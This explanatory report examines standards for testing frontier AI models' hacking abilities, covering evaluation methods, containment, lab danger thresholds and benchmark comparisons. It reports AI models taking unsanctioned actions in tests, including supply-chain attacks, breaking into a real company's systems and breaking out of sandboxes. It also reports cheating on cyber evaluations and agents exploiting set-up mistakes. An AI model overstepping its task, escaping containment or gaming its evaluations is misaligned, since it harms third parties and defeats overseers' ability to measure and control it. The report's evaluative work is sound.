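# Are there adequate standards for testing the hacking abilities of frontier AI models?

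## What is a cyber evaluation, and what would a standard for it cover?

A cyber evaluation is a test of how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, run these tests before they release a model, and several also let outside firms and government institutes run their own. The results affect whether a lab releases the model, to whom, and with what protections. Much of the concern is about autonomous offensive capability, the ability to complete a multi-stage attack without human help. The same skills are also useful for defense, since a defender has to find a weakness before fixing it.

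A vulnerability is a flaw in a program or in its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner did not mean to allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw to gain access. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Exploiting a known vulnerability may only require following published instructions, but finding a zero-day takes original work. A model that could do so reliably would threaten even owners who install every update.

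### Who runs the tests

- The frontier labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, test their own models and publish results in a system card, the document that accompanies a release.
- Irregular, a private security firm, runs simulated attacks with unreleased models for several labs, which are its customers.
- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, receives models before release under voluntary agreements; in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.
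- CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, leads unclassified evaluations of commercial models, also under voluntary agreements, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out. The longer acronym dates from autumn 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", a change that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.
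- METR, a research non-profit, studies what frontier models can do on their own and also compares company policies; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve developers.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), publishes the practices on which its members agree.

### One evaluation from start to finish

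Before seeing the AI model, the tester draws up a threat model, an account of who might attack what, by which steps, and where help from an AI would matter most. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described a kind of preregistration in which staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and colleagues review them, before anyone connects the model. They do this mainly because time is short, as release may be days away. The practice also makes it harder to choose a flattering measure once the results are in.

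The lab then hands over a pre-release model, ideally in more than one form. UK AISI asks for the version the lab plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to turn off other safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that scan conversations for dangerous content), and to train the model further on relevant tasks. With safeguards on, a tester could easily think the model is unable to do a task when it is only refusing.

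A language model by itself only produces text. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps a memory of earlier steps and repeats the cycle. Getting the model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, which includes choosing the prompts, hacking tools and token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt). Testers should tune the harness and these choices on one set of tasks and score the model on another, since tuning them to the test itself would overstate the model's ability. Understating its ability is harder to rule out. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it was still far from being able to claim that it got as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might.

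The next part of an evaluation is the target. In a capture-the-flag task, the simplest common design, the tester plants a weakness in a system and hides a string, the flag, behind it. Irregular gives the model a goal, some details of the environment, instructions for the tools and a limited number of interactions. The flag is usually made of random characters that no one could guess, and the software records a success when it appears in the model's commands or output. A cyber range is a larger target, a simulated network of machines that the model may have to map before stealing a password on one computer and using it to reach another. Testers can give partial credit for each stage of a range, which shows how close a model came even when it failed.

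A model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task and report a success rate. How alarming a rate is depends on whether the attacker can retry unnoticed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs would then have about a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 tries. An attacker who would be exposed by a single failure has only a 5% chance. Testers also need a baseline, either human experts or an earlier model, to tell whether a rate represents a new danger.

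Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that before a release the firm typically runs at least thousands of simulations, on the model due for release and at least one other for comparison, and usually has about 48 to 72 hours to do it. UK AISI's 2024 plan allowed a few days for automated tests alone, one to two weeks for tests with hand-tuned elicitation, and several weeks for the most thorough work by human experts. AISI had low confidence that the quick tests would show a model's best performance. The comparison is rough because Irregular builds elaborate environments in advance, but three days still leave little time to find out whether another prompt or tool would raise the score.

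Outside testers send their findings to the lab that built the model. The lab uses these and its own findings to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the lab's own policy requires stronger protections. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises against basing that decision on any single evaluation and says that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review before employees can use it and another before it is released to customers. An internal advisory group may review the company's decision and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

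### Capability, safeguards and staying within the task

Evaluators need separate tests for whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, whether a user can get it to carry one out, and whether it does so unasked.

The evaluation described above measures capability. In a safeguard test, testers turn the same model's protections back on and look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around them. The Frontier Model Forum describes labs testing with and without protections, and again as close to release as possible, because late training can change a model's abilities. Jailbreaks are still difficult to compare across labs. In November 2026 the Forum published a draft scale that grades a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures, including how much ability it unlocks and how easily someone could find it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reported that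 the draft is open for comment until 21 December and that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

Tests of whether a model stays within its task look for unsanctioned actions, meaning actions its instructions did not allow. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines the serious cases as "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so a model that obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page falls outside the definition. UK AISI tests directly for unsanctioned actions. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software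 that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

A good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on another. Filters that catch harmful requests do little to stop a model that oversteps by itself, because there is no harmful request to catch. Overstepping can also corrupt a capability score, because a model that gets the flag through a leak in the test software has not shown that it can hack the target. In July 2026, UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

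### What a standard can govern

A "standard" can be a formal technical standard, government guidance, an industry agreement or a company's own policy, and these differ greatly in force. Most of what exists for cyber evaluations is voluntary guidance. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It proposes developing best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements. AISI (2026) reported that an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance document on best practice only in July 2026. A standard for these tests, legally binding or not, can govern measurement, containment, reporting and outside checking.

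Measurement covers the choice of targets, the harness, the elicitation, the number of attempts, the token budget, the scoring and the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' results are hard to compare because they use different elicitation methods. Two labs might report the same score on the same tasks after giving their models different tools and budgets. UK AISI publishes much of its testing software, and its Engineering Playbook offers a design that other organisations can copy. Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but each tester still has to choose the settings.

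Containment means the measures that keep a model's actions inside the test environment: limits on network access, isolation from other systems, live monitoring and a means of shutting the model down. These measures can make a test less realistic. Irregular maintains that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet. OpenAI has concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. After tested models acted against real organisations in 2026, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls, and around 1 October it announced that it could resume most evaluation work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In their practices, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible, and warn testers that agents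 will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

Reporting rules can cover both results and accidents. Readers of results need to know at least the model version, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of such tests, usefully proposes checking whether an evaluator that discovers three months later that it misconfigured a harness could tell a customer whether that customer's runs were affected. The evaluator could do so only if it had recorded each run's version and configuration. For accidents, the US agencies' practices call for coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and disclosing the accident publicly.

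Outside checking covers who may test a model or examine a lab's evidence, how much access and time they get, and how freely they can publish. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights that the US practices encourage developers to work with independent external auditors. Outside testers vary in how independent they are. A government institute has no stake in a product's sales but may depend on the lab's goodwill for access, while a security firm is outside the lab but has it as a customer. UK AISI said in 2024 that the science was too new for any outside tester to certify a system as safe.

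### The test of adequacy

A standard could cover all of this and still be poor, so it should be judged by the results it produces. An adequate standard would produce results that support a decision about a capability threshold, that another tester can repeat and that outsiders can check. It would also keep the testing from harming third parties.

To support a decision, a result must connect to a threshold that the lab set beforehand. In 2024, UK AISI said it aimed to match each threshold with a set of evaluations and define in advance which scores would count as above it. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed as open questions what it means to "significantly" enable an attacker and how test performance translates into risk. Another difficulty is saturation, when models solve nearly every task in a test. A full score then establishes a minimum level of ability, but not how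 far beyond it the model can go.

Repeatability means that a second tester with the same model version, tasks, harness and budget gets the same success rate, within sampling error. That error can be large when there are few runs. Three successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. With 300 successes in 1,000 runs, the range narrows to about 27% to 33%. Tests are also hard to repeat because testers keep their best tasks private, since a model may have been trained on tasks and solutions that are public. Anyone who wants to repeat such a test needs confidential access to its tasks or an equivalent set.

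An outsider should be able to check whether an evaluation's conclusion follows from its evidence without rerunning the tests. But the full evidence includes working attack methods and commercial secrets, and UK AISI prefers not to reveal its whole methodology to the labs it tests. Reviewers bound by confidentiality rules will therefore have to do some of the checking, while the public gets a less detailed account.

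The condition about third parties is strict because even a rare incident can happen when there are many runs. Irregular says the incidents it investigated occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one incident in 5,000 independent runs.

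## When does a lab call a model's hacking ability dangerous?

A lab usually decides for itself what level of hacking ability makes its model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Each of the Frontier Model Forum's six member firms has published a "frontier AI framework", a policy that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger for hacking, and the company has declared that its models reached both.

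### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three areas it tracks are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from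 start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI reasons that a High model would add to the threat from existing kinds of attack, while a Critical one could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

Neither definition contains a number. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, however thoroughly testers try to draw out its abilities. It may also use slower methods, such as probing by human experts or tests by outside evaluators. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a score above the threshold does not by itself establish that the model has reached the level.

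OpenAI's internal advisory group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to.

If OpenAI rates a model High, it must apply security controls during development and have safeguards against misuse before release. To use the model at large scale inside the company, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model causing harm of its own accord. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

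### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's models improved quickly at hacking tests in late 2025. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* still placed GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, below that level. In February 2026 the company treated a model as High for the first time, rating GPT-5.3-Codex that way as a precaution. By July it was treating all three models in a new family as High, including the cheapest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

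In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests on an upcoming model, Astra, the company could not rule out Critical ability, the next level up. OpenAI tightened the isolation and monitoring around the model and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The evidence included expert-led assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

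OpenAI went on to rate more models Critical. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. It rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, as Mehraj reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work. Both are rated Critical, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Eleven weeks after OpenAI first used Critical, its top rating, the rating applied to a mid-priced product on ordinary ChatGPT plans. Infobae also reported that no model had broken into a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. A model can evidently be rated Critical and still fail against the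 best defenses, which fits a definition that requires "many" hardened systems rather than all of them.

The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework, which requires a halt to development, applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI decides when that has happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, which the company began after models under test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back, and four days later it classified Astra as Critical, by which time it judged the safeguards sufficient. While OpenAI could say only that it was unable to rule out the Critical level, the rule arguably did not bind it.

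The promised update is also a weak point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definitions, in nearly the same words. *Path to Astra* does state that safeguards at this level must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. These requirements are much less precise than a standard an outsider could check, though OpenAI could reasonably call them a specification.

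OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a Critical model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is more permissive than Axios's December 2025 description of Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. It is unclear how much assurance is sufficient, a problem the newsletter ailabwatch raised in 2025 about the safeguards for High models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter's critique, found the new version clearly better than the old one but "super vague" on the High standard, with no indication of how much assurance would be enough. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" matters more now that it governs the release of Critical models, the top level.

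### The other labs' thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report sets out its members' cyber thresholds as of January. xAI has no entry because it is not a member. Anthropic's entry predates version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect later in February. The comparison covers only the wording of each threshold, not who decides whether a model has crossed it or what must happen if it has.

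| Lab | Cyber threshold in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond what public tools offer, that lets a moderately skilled attacker discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | The ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware or running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect |
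| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta | Any of three outcomes: automated end-to-end takeover of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection; automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them; widespread economic damage through scaled fraud |
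| Microsoft | High: meaningful help for a low-to-medium skilled attacker with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: meaningful help for a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or novel strategies against hardened targets for an expert, well-resourced one |
| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Critical: zero-day exploits in many hardened systems without human help, or novel end-to-end attacks from only a high-level goal |

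Meta's thresholds describe events in the world, which the Forum classes as outcome thresholds. The other firms' thresholds describe what a model can do or help someone do, which the Forum classes as capability thresholds. The Forum considers capability easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than the computing power used in training. Google DeepMind's threshold is also a capability threshold, but it depends on expected harm, which no hacking test measures directly, so someone has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, whom they would target, and how much additional damage they would do.

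### How much do the labs agree?

The Forum claims an "emerging consensus" on two core thresholds. One is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is whether an AI system can carry out a complete attack without human intervention.

The entries support this only loosely. Only Microsoft's refers to low-skilled attackers. Amazon's describes a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work. Only Meta's and OpenAI's cover automated attacks from end to end, while Anthropic's covers automating attacks without specifying how much of an attack the model must do alone. No firm's entry clearly contains both of the core thresholds. The full policies may contain more, since the Forum included only the thresholds it saw as shared. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example,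 includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors in its definition of cyber risk.

The labs agree much more on zero-days. Five of the six entries, all but Google DeepMind's, mention the discovery of new vulnerabilities, which supports the Forum's observation that nearly every company treats this as a major marker. But finding a new vulnerability is one step in an attack, and a model could be good at it without being able to carry out the whole attack.

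The two thresholds call for different tests. A lab can test for autonomous attacks by putting a model in a cyber range. To measure how much the model helps novices, the lab needs a controlled trial that compares people who have the model with people who have only search engines and existing tools. A lab that uses only cyber ranges could miss a model that helps novices a great deal but is poor at carrying out attacks itself.

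The meaning of "significant" help is unsettled, and the Forum acknowledges that there is also little agreement on which security practices make a target well protected. Most of the frameworks barely cover highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm.

### One finding under six policies

In early December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every uninterrupted run. This is close to a model taking over a hardened simulated company network unaided. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error had started both models further inside the network than the researchers intended, though without login credentials.

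Under OpenAI's framework, the finding is strong evidence for a High rating, whose definition includes automated end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is weaker evidence for Critical, because a test on a simulated network cannot show that a model finds zero-days in many real-world systems. The case for Critical would have to rest on novel end-to-end attacks, and the tester would need to show that the model's strategy was new and that its instructions contained little more than the goal. It is also doubtful that an attack is end-to-end if the model starts inside the network and skips the break-in. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical on other evidence, so the December result did not change their status.

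Meta's first threshold is the closest match, because it describes almost the same event. The remaining disputes would be over whether the simulated network is of "corporate scale" and whether its protections, such as up-to-date patches and a second login step, amount to best practice. Zero Energy represents a small company, so Meta could argue that it is too small.

Anthropic's January wording requires sophisticated and destructive attacks, though extensive intrusions also count if they are hard to detect. Taking control of a network is not in itself destructive, but a model that can do it may well be able to cause destruction too. To test whether an intrusion is hard to detect, the tester would need defenders who were trying to detect the model. UK AISI cautioned that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace an active security team.

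Whether Amazon would call the model's hacking ability dangerous depends on how the attack succeeded. If the model used stolen passwords and careless settings, it discovered no new, high-value vulnerability and so did not meet Amazon's threshold. Microsoft would have to consider who benefits. A fully autonomous attack seems to help low-skilled users most, since the attack itself requires no knowledge from them, but someone would still have to show that such users could set the model up and point it at a real target. Google DeepMind would need an estimate of expected harm before it could decide.

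Based on the same experiment, two labs would therefore probably call the model's hacking ability dangerous, two more arguably would, and the other two would ask for different information. Some of that variation comes from real disagreement about what is dangerous, but much of it comes from terms that nobody has defined, such as "hardened" and "novel".

### Should labs set their own thresholds?

The best argument for leaving thresholds to the labs is that nobody yet knows the right ones. The Forum points out that an ability considered advanced now may later become common in defensive work. A common threshold written in 2024 might already be obsolete. Separate policies let firms try different approaches, and Meta's covers fraud, which no other entry does. Labs can also act fast. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day. A committee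 of rival firms or governments would be unlikely to move that quickly.

Labs also release models in different ways, and a company that lets anyone download a model has more to worry about than one that can monitor its users. That is a good reason for different safeguards and more thorough tests, but a poor one for defining a dangerous ability differently.

However, companies have a conflict of interest when they judge whether their own models are dangerous and define what "dangerous" means, because a finding of danger could delay a release. The ratings are also hard to compare. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level named Critical, but a model could reach Microsoft's by helping a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, and that would not be enough to reach OpenAI's.

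One lab's weak threshold can also affect another's protections. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but any adjustment still starts from what the least careful lab has done.

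In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI urges governments to establish "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability and calls for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. Uniform disclosure would make it easier to see where labs differ, but they could still define dangerous hacking ability differently.

The case for common thresholds is strongest if they are kept minimal. Labs could agree on what counts as a hardened target, how much human help an "autonomous" attack may include, and which abilities always require stronger protections, while keeping additional or stricter thresholds of their own. The Forum has already suggested seeking consensus on "significant" help and "state of the art" security. Agreement on those terms would have settled most of the disputes in the network example before anyone ran the test.

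## How do the labs' own cyber tests compare?

Since the labs' danger thresholds contain few numbers, a model's rating depends heavily on which tests a lab runs and how it scores them. OpenAI and Anthropic use some tests with the same names, but their published scores still can't be used to rank their models. Even within one lab's results, a model can get full marks on one exploit-writing test and less than half on another.

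### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes six automated cyber tests, four of them public benchmarks and two internal. OpenAI's experts also tested the model on real, hardened software, and Irregular ran separate tests. OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag set and another test, CVE-Bench, because both are saturated. That makes long-term progress harder to track, since no newer test appears to continue the 2025 capture-the-flag scores on the same scale. But OpenAI did run Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new tests, so readers can compare those two models.

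Anthropic releases one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to organisations Anthropic has vetted. For Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, Anthropic highlighted a test called CVE Rediscovery (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws). The model rediscovered 89.6% of the test's 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

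Anthropic has used other tests on earlier models in the line. In the card for Mythos 5.1, it reported results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses, and on the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 tests. Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* lists CyberGym and CyScenarioBench among the tests for Mythos 5. Irregular ran CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack tasks, on Astra as well.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos line |
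|---|---|---|
| Tests | ExploitBench, an internal update of it, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench, Sandbox Bench, expert-led assessments | Mythos 5.2: CVE Rediscovery. Mythos 5.1: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147. Mythos 5: CyberGym, CyScenarioBench and others |
| Public or private | Four public benchmarks; the rest internal | CVE Rediscovery is internal; ExploitBench and ExploitGym are public |
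| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Off for Opus 5.5, the comparison model on CVE Rediscovery; Mythos itself has looser safeguards than Fable |
| Comparison models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 (for Mythos 5.2); Opus 5 (for Mythos 5.1) |
| Outside testers | Irregular, on hacking ability | UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR, on the model underlying Mythos 5.2 |

### Why Astra scored both 100% and 42%

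ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. On ExploitGym it scored 42.4%, up from Sol's 30.3%, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. Astra therefore appears to have mastered the skill on one test but to fail more often than it succeeds on the other.

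Much of the gap probably comes from the targets and the scoring. ExploitBench contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and debugging tools. It can collect up to 16 flags, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker likes). The model gets five attempts, and the scorer combines the flags from all of them. A single attempt that achieves arbitrary code execution earns full marks for that vulnerability.

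ExploitGym has 869 challenges: 502 in programs written in C and C++, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model starts with more help, because it also receives an input that triggers the vulnerability. But it gets no partial credit. To pass, it must run code on a remote target to retrieve a flag, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended vulnerability.

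One of Astra's runs shows how much that last rule matters. On an ExploitBench task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used it to achieve arbitrary code execution. ExploitGym's judge should reject such a run, whereas ExploitBench gives full marks for arbitrary code execution. OpenAI warns that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities in training (contamination) may have inflated its ExploitBench results.

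To reduce this problem, OpenAI built its own update of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff in April. Astra still achieved arbitrary code execution much more often than Sol, with far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days. These are better evidence of skill than the perfect score on the public version, because the model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

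| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Attempts | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8 | Partial credit; full marks for arbitrary code execution | Combined over five | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | Code execution through the intended flaw | Not stated | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs to analyse without source code | All six objectives met | Best of four | 99.2% | 68.7% |
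| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets, nearly all with zero-days | Flag recovered | Not stated | 45.5% | 4.5% |

The size of Astra's lead over Sol also depends on the test. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high on ExploitBench and ten times as high on Sandbox Bench, an internal test of whether a model can break software used to confine AI agents. A score of 78.5% leaves little room for improvement, so ExploitBench could not have shown a large gain.

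The Sandbox Bench ratio is very imprecise because it is based on only 22 targets, of which Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one. If the targets are a random sample of similar software, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 68%, at 95% confidence. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be fivefold or twentyfold. SRE-Bench's results are also less precise than its 262 tasks would suggest, because the tasks come from only 19 original programs and a model that understands one program can probably solve several of its variants.

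OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests in the same card, but gives none in the text on its cyber capability tests. The text also omits the token cap for ExploitGym. OpenAI plots success on that test against the number of tokens the model wrote, and explains that it capped tokens but not time.

The expert-led assessments are closer to a real attacker's work. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. The experts were allowed to intervene for safety and check results, but not to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Its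 attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

This is impressive, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the mistake with the browser build. But OpenAI refers to "several" such assessments, describes results for only two targets, and doesn't give the number of runs. The results show that Astra can do this, which matters most for the Critical definition, but not how often it would succeed.

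### How large a step was Mythos 5.2?

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. On CVE Rediscovery, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of the flaws with its safeguards disabled, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. That difference can be reported as 8.3 percentage points, as 10.2% more flaws found, or as 44% fewer flaws missed (about 190 instead of about 342). All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one may get the wrong impression.

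Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other cyber evaluations. This result, given in a footnote, affects the comparison more than the choice of percentage does. CVE Rediscovery measures only how well a model finds flaws, so the evidence supports the claim that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5 at searching code for weaknesses, but not that it is a more dangerous attacker in general.

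Reports from users suggest a larger gain in bug-finding. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 when each scanned Firefox. On CVE Rediscovery, the newer model found only 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1. Finding unpublished bugs in real code may be a better test, because a newer model may have seen more of the published CVEs in training, which could raise its score without any gain in skill. But Mozilla has worked closely with Anthropic all year, and the two scanning campaigns took place at different times, so they are not a controlled comparison.

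### Which version of the model took the test?

OpenAI ran the capability tests without the safeguards that protect the released product. This is the right choice for estimating danger, since safeguards can fail and anyone who stole the model could remove them. However, the headline scores are therefore for a system that most customers never use.

OpenAI's tests of the released configurations show how much safeguards affect the results. When users ask for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw is real, Astra completes 2.4% of the tasks with standard safeguards and 92% through Daybreak Blue, a program for approved defenders. Sol, its less capable predecessor, completes 5% and 90%, so Astra completes fewer of these tasks than Sol under standard safeguards. In a separate evaluation of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of the requests even with Daybreak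 Blue.

With external filters off, a model may still refuse some tasks, and OpenAI allows for this in its biology tests. On one of them, Astra scored 63.3% before adjustment and 90.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The indicative threshold was 80%, so Astra exceeded it only with the adjustment. OpenAI doesn't mention such an adjustment, or a helpful-only version of the model, in its account of the cyber capability tests. If Astra refused some of the cyber tasks, its scores understate its ability.

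A researcher who bought ordinary access to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and gave it hacking tasks would partly be testing an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic uses to answer the high-risk cyber requests that Fable blocks. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so the newer version could score higher on such a test just because it answered more of the questions itself.

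### Same name, different test

Both labs' cards include scores for ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but OpenAI's description of its own settings is a good reason not to compare them directly.

OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring between its GPT-5.6 Sol card and its Astra card to match the public leaderboard more closely, and updated the software that runs the test. Together these changes raised scores slightly, so results are not strictly comparable even between these two OpenAI cards. For ExploitGym, OpenAI used an updated edition that keeps the test environment offline and prevents the model from installing extra software during a run. A model tested on the earlier edition would have had more options, including more ways to cheat.

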